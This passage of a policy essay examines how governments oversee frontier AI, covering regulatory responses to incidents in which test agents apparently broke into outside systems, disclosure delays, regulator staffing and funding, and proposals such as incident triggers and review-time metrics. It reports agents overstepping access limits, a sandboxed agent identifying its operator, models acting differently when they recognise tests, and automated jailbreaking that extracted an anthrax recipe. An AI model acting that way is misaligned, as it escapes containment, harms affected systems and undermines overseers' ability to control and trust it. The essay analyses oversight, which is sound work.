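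Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts some research, but the sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

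If the Commission wins such a case, its remedies may not suit the problem. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but that would have little effect on an experimental model the company never meant to sell. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and now uses another. A fine would still penalize the company, and an order to change how it contains its tests would do more to prevent a repeat. Pandit suggests that regulators could require limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

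### Australia plans a regulator

Australia had no AI law to enforce, so it responded through a parliamentary inquiry into AI and a government review. Members of the inquiry questioned OpenAI in October, and its committee sent early advice to the prime minister on 12 October. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review. One was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, when AI systems misbehave or agents cause security incidents.

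On 10 November, less than two months after Albanese's office learned of the break-in, the government announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

1. maintain security controls during development as well as after release;
2. identify and manage serious risks;
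3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
5. publish their safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the existing AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The first duty expressly covers development, so it would avoid much of the argument over testing that has complicated the EU's case. But the government will not introduce the legislation until 2027, and it has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly", though the incidents show how much depends on those definitions.

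The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent", which would make a company guilty if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions, but it is unclear how that law applies when a model acts in a way nobody at the company intended. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

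The government has been less open about its own part. It published the review's recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether the review examined the nine days it took for the news to reach his office.

### Investigations in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a group of Republican state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to a Politico report relayed in 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*. Members of Congress have opened inquiries too. Attorneys general can usually demand documents and can sue, so they have a better chance of getting answers than Ryan and Casar had with a letter. Because both parties are involved, the investigations are also harder to dismiss as partisan. But the investigations began after the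 harm, and whether they lead to penalties will depend on laws that weren't written for runaway agents.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

A defender of voluntary disclosure can point out that the companies revealed a lot without a clear duty to do so. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within days of tracing it, well inside California's 15-day limit, and published a technical report alongside an outside assessment. The companies also acted faster than regulators usually do. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed training its next model.

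The Medicare case supports this view, despite Albanese's anger. Nobody in Australia had noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it by searching billions of past runs, which it might have hesitated to do if every discovery could lead to a fine. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a careless company a reason not to search for incidents. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by also requiring developers to keep and search their agents' records.

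But the companies chose what to disclose and when. OpenAI's quick admission came after Hugging Face had made the attack public, so silence would have been risky. Disclosure took much longer when the victim did not know who was responsible or did not know about the break-in. OpenAI confirmed its role in the RubyGems incident about four months after it happened, and only once a newspaper had reported it. The pauses were voluntary too, so the companies decided when they had done enough to resume. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

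The known cases are also a biased sample because they exclude any incident that a company found and kept quiet about. Even after asking, the Commission could not tell whether voluntary disclosure had revealed nearly all the incidents or only a small share, so the number of disclosures is weak evidence that the system worked. The delays in the Medicare and RubyGems cases are fairly strong evidence that it did not reliably warn victims or governments in time.

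A reporting law might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI's engineers did not recognise the traffic in May as serious, so a duty to report only serious incidents would probably have produced no report. A duty to report near misses might have produced one, and an authority that also heard from RubyGems could have connected the two reports. But this duty could also overwhelm officials. If a company runs a billion agent tests and one in a million produces something odd, it would have to send 1,000 reports, most of them about harmless events.

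Companies might report near misses more readily if regulators could not use the reports against them. Australia's parliamentary committee recommended expanding such "limited use" protections, and the Rapid Review proposed exploring something similar. The 10 November announcement did not mention these protections. The protection would have to cover only the report, because if it also covered the incident, a company could avoid a penalty for a reckless test by reporting it first.

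## Do governments have the expertise to judge frontier AI?

Britain has shown that a government can hire people who test frontier models well. Few other governments have done the same, and the EU AI Office, which has the widest legal powers, has struggled to recruit. Critics of oversight conclude that most governments would be supervising companies they do not understand.

A developer's staff know what data went into a model, which training runs failed, and which tests they tried before choosing the ones they published. An official sees the finished model and whatever the company sends. The people best able to interpret that material mostly work for developers and have little financial reason to leave. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures, and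 in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. At salaries of $1m, CAISI's $10m appropriation would pay for ten people and leave nothing for computers.

Suppose a developer sends a regulator a 200-page safety case, arguing that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon because the model failed 300 test questions. The argument holds only if the testers tried hard to get good answers. A regulator with skilled staff could run its own test, but one without them could accept the safety case after checking only that it arrived on time and has the required headings. The public might then assume that someone had examined the model when nobody had. If this regulator did intervene, it could easily demand the wrong precaution, which is the main reason Shavell gives for preferring lawsuits to regulation.

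### What an overseer needs

To judge frontier AI, a government needs skilled staff, computing power, secure facilities, access to models before release, and knowledge of how developers work internally. Governments obtain each of these in a different way, so they may have plenty of one and very little of another.

Skilled staff can find weaknesses in AI safeguards that an official who asked each question once would miss. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at UK AISI tested whether a chatbot would explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in only about six hours.

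Computing power is the easiest part to buy. Testers need it to run large-scale automated attacks and to study open-weight models on their own machines. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5bn worth of computing in Britain's public research facilities.

Secure facilities matter because an unreleased model is worth stealing and test results can contain working instructions for an attack. The model itself can also be a security risk. In an experiment that the AI Security Institute described in April 2026, researchers ran an AI agent on their own platform inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A ministry with ordinary office computers would be much less able to contain a more capable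 agent.

A government can get access to unreleased models by agreement or by law, but it is harder to learn how developers work. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, whereas the institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches. These accounts could both be true if companies describe some of their methods but keep training details private. In either case, the companies decide what to share. This limits even very good testers, who may not be able to tell whether a finished model did well on a safety test because it is safe or because the developer trained it on similar questions.

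*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling how AI is deployed. The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed secret work by intelligence agencies.

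### UK AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office compared

UK AISI has a budget of £66m a year, or about $88m at the exchange rate The New York Times used. Published comparisons with its American counterpart, CAISI, differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put it at about eight times.

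The two articles count different funding. Congress appropriated $10m for CAISSI in 2026, and a $10m loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, brings the centre's total for the year to about $15m. UK AISI's $88m is 5.9 times that total, which is the better comparison of what the two bodies can spend this year. It is 8.8 times the appropriation alone, which is a better measure of lasting commitment because the loan runs out.

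The gap is likely to grow. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120m for UK AISI. If spread over four years, for example, this would add £30m a year and raise the two ratios to about 9 and 13.

Staff numbers also need careful interpretation. UK AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, and it now reports more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees probably counts only technical staff. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in September 2025, but they share well over 100 responsibilities, many of which are unrelated to frontier models.

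| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66m a year (about $88m), before the £120m announced in October | $10m appropriation, plus about $5m a year from a loan | €46.5m, less than half of UK AISI's starting fund of £100m |
| Staff | Around 250 in August 2025; now more than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 125 in September 2025; 38 more announced in July 2026 |
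| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers | Well below what the same experts could earn in industry | About $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and included Anthropic's Mythos | Voluntary, under agreements with developers | Power to evaluate models since August 2026; no access to Mythos as of May |
| Authority over developers | None | None | Can demand information, order changes, restrict models and impose fines |

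Different institutions therefore have the expertise to judge frontier AI and the authority to act on it. UK AISI has the expertise but can't order a developer to fix a flaw. The EU AI Office can, but it first needs the expertise to find the flaw or recognise it in the developer's documents.

### CAISSI in 2026

At the start of the year, CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought he lost the job because of the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall replaced him. In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

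In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the president's new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote a letter urging the White House to let the centre publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned on 20 July after three months in the job. The Commerce Department did not explain why, but told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, would be acting director. On 13 August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, and asked the department to justify the departures and the halt to publication.

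On 12 October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, ABC News reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had a new name, but it still had no permanent director and was still not publishing.

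There are reasonable grounds for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model hacks could help attackers. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private. But publication lets outside researchers find mistakes in the tests, and it helps with recruitment because many scientists want to publish. UK AISI lists the chance to publish as a benefit in its job advertisements. CAISI cannot currently offer that, and a new recruit cannot know who will lead it in six months.

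Transformer reports that CAISSI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Yet CAISSI's tests seem to have had little effect on the administration's decision to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which came out of a contest between the president's advisers. Some people think that moving CAISSI closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. It could use both, whether or not White House control is a good idea.

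The centre's appropriation has been $10m for three years in a row. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would give it $20m a year and write its role into law, which would make the centre harder for a president to sideline. Obernolte thinks it will eventually need close to $100m, slightly more than UK AISI's present budget. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer's sources instead attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that currently caps the amount at $20m. Obernolte's bill, like the other pending AI bills, will expire in January if Congress has not passed it.

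### The EU AI Office's hiring and the Mythos model

The EU AI Office has more money than CAISSI but less freedom to hire the people it wants. Its pay scales are rigid, and some candidates accept other jobs during the several months that hiring takes. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most American, Chinese, Indian and British researchers, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The remaining pool is small, and many of Europe's best AI researchers prefer to work in the United States, London or Paris rather than Brussels.

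In September 2025 the office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. At least two of its staff had left for UK AISI that year. It had also made some strong appointments, including researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI, but it had too few experts.

AP reported in July 2026 that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began. If it also hired the 35 people it had planned to recruit by the end of 2025, and nobody left, the whole office would have about 200 staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the AI safety and compliance units alone needed at least that many.

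Anthropic's Mythos model showed how little the EU could do without a company's cooperation. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still could not test the model. A Commission spokesman avoided saying whether it had asked to. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed.

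Legal powers may still help, since the Commission could not use its power to evaluate models until August. In May it could only ask for access. UK AISI also had to ask, but it had more to offer developers. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says companies use its findings to strengthen their systems, so a developer that gives the institute access gets free help from very good testers. UK AISI also has experience handling sensitive models, whereas the Commission's spokesman gave no specifics when a journalist asked how it would keep such a model secure.

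A government with skilled testers can therefore gain access that it has no right to demand. But this access is fragile, since a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline the next test. The Commission no longer depends on developers' goodwill in the same way, at least for models on the European market, but it now needs enough people to do the testing well.

### How governments have tried to close the gap

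#### Pay and tours of duty

UK AISI pays its technical staff outside the normal civil service scale for digital jobs. Its job advertisement *Expression of Interest- Red Team* lists a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 for the most senior level, a total of £145,000 (about $195,000). Someone who leaves a $1m-a-year job to work there at that level for two years still gives up about $1.6m before tax.

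Even so, many staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join, according to The New York Times. The institute offers them early access to models, influence over policy and freedom from commercial pressure. Special pay probably works by making the sacrifice bearable for people who already want the job. No plausible government salary would attract someone who cares mainly about money.

Some UK AISI employees call their time there a "tour of duty". Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for a research job at the institute, asks applicants to be available for at least 24 months. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI should also recruit people for tours of duty, and that this requires money. Short stays bring in people who recently worked for developers and know their methods. Such knowledge is otherwise the hardest for a government to get. Secondments, in which another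 employer lends its staff, can do the same, and UK AISI's advertisements allow for them. Both arrangements could create bias if people expect to return to the industry.

They also cause constant turnover. A recruit who needs six months to learn the job and leaves after 24 spends a quarter of the stay learning. UK AISI has also lost senior people. By November 2026, it listed Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. An organisation can survive such losses if it keeps good records and has enough permanent staff, but a small one such as CAISSI could lose most of its knowledge of a subject when two or three people leave.

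A cheaper reform is to hire foreigners. UK AISI can employ almost all nationalities in technical roles and will sponsor their visas. The highest level of British security clearance usually requires at least ten years of residence, but most testing does not need that clearance. The EU could therefore choose from many more candidates if it relaxed its citizenship rule for some technical jobs.

#### Sharing tests between governments

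If ten governments each tried to build a team like UK AISI's, they would compete for the same few hundred people and repeat many of the same tests. Sharing tools and expertise would be more efficient. UK AISI has released many of its testing tools for anyone to use, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, visited Australia to advise the government before Australia opened its own institute.

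The United States and Britain have gone further and signed a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, but this has not made them equal partners. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. CAISSI might have found some that the companies did not mention, but outsiders cannot tell because the centre no longer publishes.

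Sharing also depends on the developer, which may give one government access on condition that it not share the results. A country that relies on another's tests has to accept the other's priorities. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. If a smaller country worries most about how a model handles its own language, it will probably have to test that itself.

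#### AI tools for supervisors

Supervisors can also use AI for some of this work. UK AISI's red team builds automated tools that attack a model's safeguards, so a few people can try far more prompts than they could write themselves. Similar tools could search a developer's records for signs that an agent had left the systems it was supposed to stay within. With such tools, a regulator with 20 experts might inspect as much material as one with 200 experts could without them.

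But a regulator's best tools may run on models made by the companies it supervises. If those models tend to miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, the regulator will miss it too. The regulator could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and by having people check a random sample of the results, as the Gujarat engineers did with pollution readings.

#### Can other countries copy UK AISI?

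UK AISI is the best evidence that governments can recruit AI experts. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which an incompetent team could hardly have done. Its budget is tiny compared with what AI developers spend, so other rich countries could afford a similar institute.

UK AISI is weaker evidence that governments can staff a regulator, because its researchers do not have to write binding orders or defend a fine in court. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, points out that many of them may be able to focus entirely on advanced models because they work outside a regulatory system. Some might not have joined an enforcement agency. London also has a large pool of AI researchers, and UK AISI began with strong support from the prime minister. A government could avoid part of this problem by separating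 testers from enforcers, as Australia plans to do.

Finding a flaw is also easier than showing that there are none. Once the red team has the anthrax recipe, a biologist can confirm that the safeguards failed. If the team had tried for a month and got nothing, the model might be safe, or another team might still succeed. UK AISI's record shows that it can refute a developer's claim that a model is safe, but is much weaker evidence that anyone can confirm such a claim.

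### Can people oversee what they do not understand?

Better recruitment may not be enough if AI eventually becomes too advanced for any human expert to follow. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. This assumption did not need to be stated while everyone involved was human. It matters because citizens have to be able to follow an official's reasons, and legislators have to be able to tell whether an agency is doing its job.

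Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when outsiders cannot see it, for example because a company calls it a trade secret. It is incomprehensible when people could see all of it and still not follow it. Law or better research tools can reduce opacity, but they cannot help much with reasoning that no human can follow.

He then considers what this does to accountability, which he divides, following Bovens, into transparency, answerability and the power to impose consequences. In ordinary institutions these work as separate checks. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace her. If an overseer cannot evaluate the body it oversees, all three checks weaken together. Such an overseer cannot interpret published information, tell a good answer from a bad one, or know when a penalty is due.

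Rost considers a superintelligent AI that has a limited role in government and, he assumes, at least tries to do its job. His conclusions about political legitimacy do not apply to frontier developers, which do not govern anyone. His argument about accountability still applies, because a regulator that cannot evaluate a safety case would lose all three checks in the same way.

The usual reply is that supervisors are seldom as skilled as the people they supervise. Most legislators could not run a central bank, but as Rost himself describes, they can check with the help of staff economists whether inflation is on target, and judge whether the bank's explanation fits the evidence. An AI regulator could do something similar by making developers commit to predictions. Suppose a developer states before release that its agents will enter a forbidden system in no more than one task in a million,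 and the logs later record 20 in a million. The regulator can see that the developer was badly wrong, and ask why it should trust the developer's next prediction, without understanding the model.

A regulator can also judge how a developer reached its conclusion. It can ask whether the people who ran the tests were free to report bad news, whether a second team tried to prove them wrong, and what the company did with the results. Answering these questions takes investigative experience more than programming skill, and governments already employ many experienced investigators to oversee banking and aviation.

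This reply works well for today's companies. Their staff are human, and a government can hire from the same pool, so regulators could understand most of what they don't know if they had access to it. The reply works less well if the models themselves become the problem. Rost warns that a far more capable system could anticipate the measures people use to judge it and shape them to its advantage. Current models already show a mild version of this when they recognise a test and behave differently. The reply also depends on people seeing results in time to act on them. Inflation figures come out every month, but a developer's mistake about a catastrophic risk might not be clear until the catastrophe happens.

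At that point the developer's own staff might not understand the model either. A regulator would need only modest expertise to discover this, because it could ask the staff to explain why the model is safe and have independent experts look for gaps in the answer. If the staff could not explain it, the regulator could block the release, provided the law put the burden of proof on the developer. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, and New York's RAISE Act will not either when it takes effect in January 2027.

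## Can government oversight keep up with the speed of AI?

Legislatures write laws much more slowly than companies build AI models, and that is unlikely to change. But oversight under an existing law can be fast. An agency can update a definition in months, and an inspector stationed at a company may hear about a problem the same day. This could be enough if AI keeps advancing at roughly its present rate. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, governments may have to limit how fast it advances, because no agency could adapt quickly enough.

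### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why governments often can't solve the pacing problem by starting earlier. When a technology is new, a government can easily change its direction but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Around 1900, for example, a city could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw suburbs where daily life would depend on them.

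Nobody fully understands a new AI model when it comes out, yet the industry is already hard for governments to redirect. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517bn in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting for years. A long pause would now disrupt far more contracts than it would have in 2023.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) similarly recommends that governments act on the best evidence they have, say what they are unsure of, and review their AI rules every three or six months. Xavier draws this from existing research and has not tested it.

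### How far behind is the law?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, 64 months later. One measure of AI progress over that period is the length of the tasks that models can complete. The research group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's long-run estimate is that this length doubles about every seven months, while more recent estimates are closer to four.

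Over 64 months, the length of the tasks AI models can do would double about nine times at a rate of one doubling every seven months, or sixteen times at one every four months. Starting from a task that takes a person one minute, nine doublings would reach a full working day, and sixteen would reach about half a year of full-time work. A small disagreement about the rate therefore leads to very different predictions of what AI will be able to do by the time a law is passed and enforced.

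This measure shows that models can do much longer tasks than they could when lawmakers began. It does not show how dangerous the models are, and a model that fails half the time is not reliable enough for many jobs. Most of the test tasks are also in software and similar fields, where answers are easy to check.

It also doesn't show that the AI Act is nine or sixteen doublings out of date. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so those rules are newer than the proposal. The last 24 of the 64 months were time the EU gave companies and regulators to prepare after the Act entered into force. Some duties also stay useful as models improve. A duty to report serious incidents is as useful for a model that works alone for a week as for one that works for a minute. And some legislatures are faster, such as California's, which passed SB 53 in nine months.

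A government can be slow to notice that AI has changed, slow to decide what to do about it, or slow to make law. A faster legislature would help only with the last.

### Making law that does not need constant rewriting

A legislature can write broad duties into a statute and let an agency decide which models those duties cover. If developers find a cheaper way to train dangerous models, the agency can change the definition without waiting for a new law. The definition should not rest on training scale alone. Xavier points out that many recent gains came from refining models after their main training run, or from letting them compute for longer before they answer.

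The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, takes this approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would allow CAISI, the government's testing centre, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Congress would not have to choose the limits itself. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for between two and a half and four and a half doublings. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, which would give the government some protection in the meantime.

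Agencies can be slow too. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) makes this point in an annotated critique of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Congress could avoid this delay with AI by writing a provisional definition into the statute, which would apply until the agency produced a better one.

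OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan also warns that Congress could do this at once, while federal tests and standards would take years to develop, so there might be no working rules for a time. Such a gap has become less likely since June, because none of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) think states may move faster than Congress anyway.

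### Rules for companies instead of single models

Rules that apply to one model at a time can miss the newest models. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500m from it in the previous year. A system released last month would probably not qualify, however dangerous it was.

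The bill would also not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in a test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

A rule that applies to companies rather than individual models would avoid these gaps. Any company that has trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, admit inspectors and secure all its advanced models, including unreleased ones. The regulator would not have to decide with each new model whether the company is covered. SB 53 partly works this way, because a developer's revenue and past training determine most of its duties.

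However, a rule that covers only large companies would miss a small company that builds something dangerous, and it could burden a large company's harmless products. The best arrangement is probably to place the standing duties on companies and add stricter duties for models that turn out to be dangerous.

### Noticing change with two clocks

A regulator that waits for an annual report will notice changes late. Regular reporting and inspectors inside AI companies would shorten the delay. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in those companies. But inspectors also need a way to tell whether they are falling behind.

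Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each new model generation. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review that it specified in advance. The team would examine what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

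Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, and one team needs three months to review each. The second model has to wait a month before the team can start on it, and each later model waits a month longer than the one before. When the team finishes reviewing the sixth model, the company has just completed its tenth. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt".

Review time alone does not show whether a model is safe or whether the team understood it. The point where the two times are equal has no special significance either. The times are more useful alongside a published rule about what the company must finish before its next step. For example, the company might promise not to train a new model until the team has investigated every serious incident involving the last one.

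A company could publish both numbers next month without waiting for a law or revealing how its models work. It could also manipulate them by starting to measure building time late or by asking for a superficial review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an outside supervisor to eventually measure these times and keep the original logs.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Officials may notice a problem in time and still hesitate to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank that collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power. Stopping a large company is costly, and officials can always find a reason to wait for more evidence.

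Stock exchanges deal with this by deciding beforehand when to stop trading, so nobody has to argue during a panic about whether a fall is serious enough. In the United States, trading in shares usually stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close.

An AI regulator could set similar triggers. If an agent sent unauthorised traffic to the outside world, for example, the developer would have to stop that type of test until an independent team had found the cause. This rule might have stopped OpenAI's tests in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also have stopped many tests over harmless mistakes, so the regulator would have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack prevented.

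A trigger for a dangerous ability is much harder to write than one for a market fall. Everyone can see that an index has fallen 7%, but experts may disagree about whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a fixed rule does not remove judgement, since people still have to decide what to measure and whether the model has crossed the line. Triggers will therefore work best for events that leave a clear record, such as an agent entering another company's computers.

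### Borrowing from bank supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked banks one by one. They missed the danger that many banks with similar risks would fail together. Supervisors now also watch the financial system as a whole. When lending grows unusually fast, they can make banks hold more capital to absorb losses.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar system for the models that developers use internally. Companies and outside testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a team that already had a plan for that type of threat. The clearinghouse would see when the same trick had defeated the safeguards at two companies, even if neither company knew about the other's failure.

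Safeguards would also become stricter as a model's possible impact grew. Mehta estimates this impact by multiplying the computing power used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. Suppose a model scores 100 for computing power, 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, which gives 8. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40. The developer would then have to do more testing, undergo more independent audits or slow the rollout, even though it had not retrained the model. A rule that applied only to new model releases would not cover this change.

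A separate index would track how fast the whole industry is advancing. Requirements would tighten when progress sped up and relax when it slowed. Officials could depart from the index, but they would have to explain why in public.

Mehta acknowledges that AI differs from banking in several ways. Nobody can audit a model's capability the way accountants can check a bank's balance sheet. AI also changes within weeks or months, while credit booms take years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nothing similar would help after a harmful model had spread.

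Another weakness of the scoring is that autonomy is relative. The most autonomous model always scores 1, so the score would not rise if every company's agents became twice as autonomous. Mehta's index partly makes up for this by including agent test results. Still, nobody has tried any of these measures, and precise-looking scores could make officials overconfident. The clearinghouse is the more promising part of the proposal for now because it could start work before anyone agreed on how to calculate a score.

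### When the testers run out of time

OpenAI's blueprint would make testing before release compulsory, but the requirement would be weak. It would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise. Even then, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the deadline was missed. In a provision-by-provision critique, Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as much as CAISI's capacity allowed.

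Suppose CAISI has 20 testers who each spend 40 weeks a year testing, for a total of 800 staff-weeks. If a good test takes ten people four weeks, or 40 staff-weeks, CAISI can complete 20 tests a year.

| Models that need a test each year | Share tested at 40 staff-weeks each | Share tested at 80 staff-weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 25% |
| 80 | 25% | 12.5% |

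More capable models may take longer to test and may also help companies release new models more often. If the number of models doubled from 20 to 40 and the time needed to test each one doubled from 40 to 80 staff-weeks, the share that CAISI could test with the same staff would fall from 100% to 25%, even with no change in the law.

Even these yearly figures are optimistic, because companies often release models at about the same time. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month, with a 30-day deadline, 20 testers could finish only two tests. The other three companies could release their models untested, even though CAISI had enough staff for the year. A developer that expected a bad result might choose to submit in a busy month.

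OpenAI's proposal would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. This could embarrass a company that ignored a serious warning. But if CAISI ran out of time, there might be no findings to publish, so the developer would escape this pressure as well.

Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could delay useful products for months, and a hostile government could block a company by never finishing the test. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would allow a 30-day extension after the first 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. With that extension, the government in the example could test four of the five models. The bill is stronger than OpenAI's plan because developers would generally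 have to follow the testers' recommendations, but they could still release a model if the government ran out of time.

Governments could also increase the number of testers as the number of models grows. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and a drug is not approved just because its review is late. But fees would not quickly produce more experts, whom governments already struggle to recruit. Khan expects expert staff to be scarcer than computing power, because testing a model takes much less computing than training it.

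### What if AI speeds up its own development?

A test before public release may come too late if a company first uses the model to build its successor. Mehta notes that companies often use their most capable models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors examine this internal use periodically, but its mandatory government test applies only before public release. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use too.

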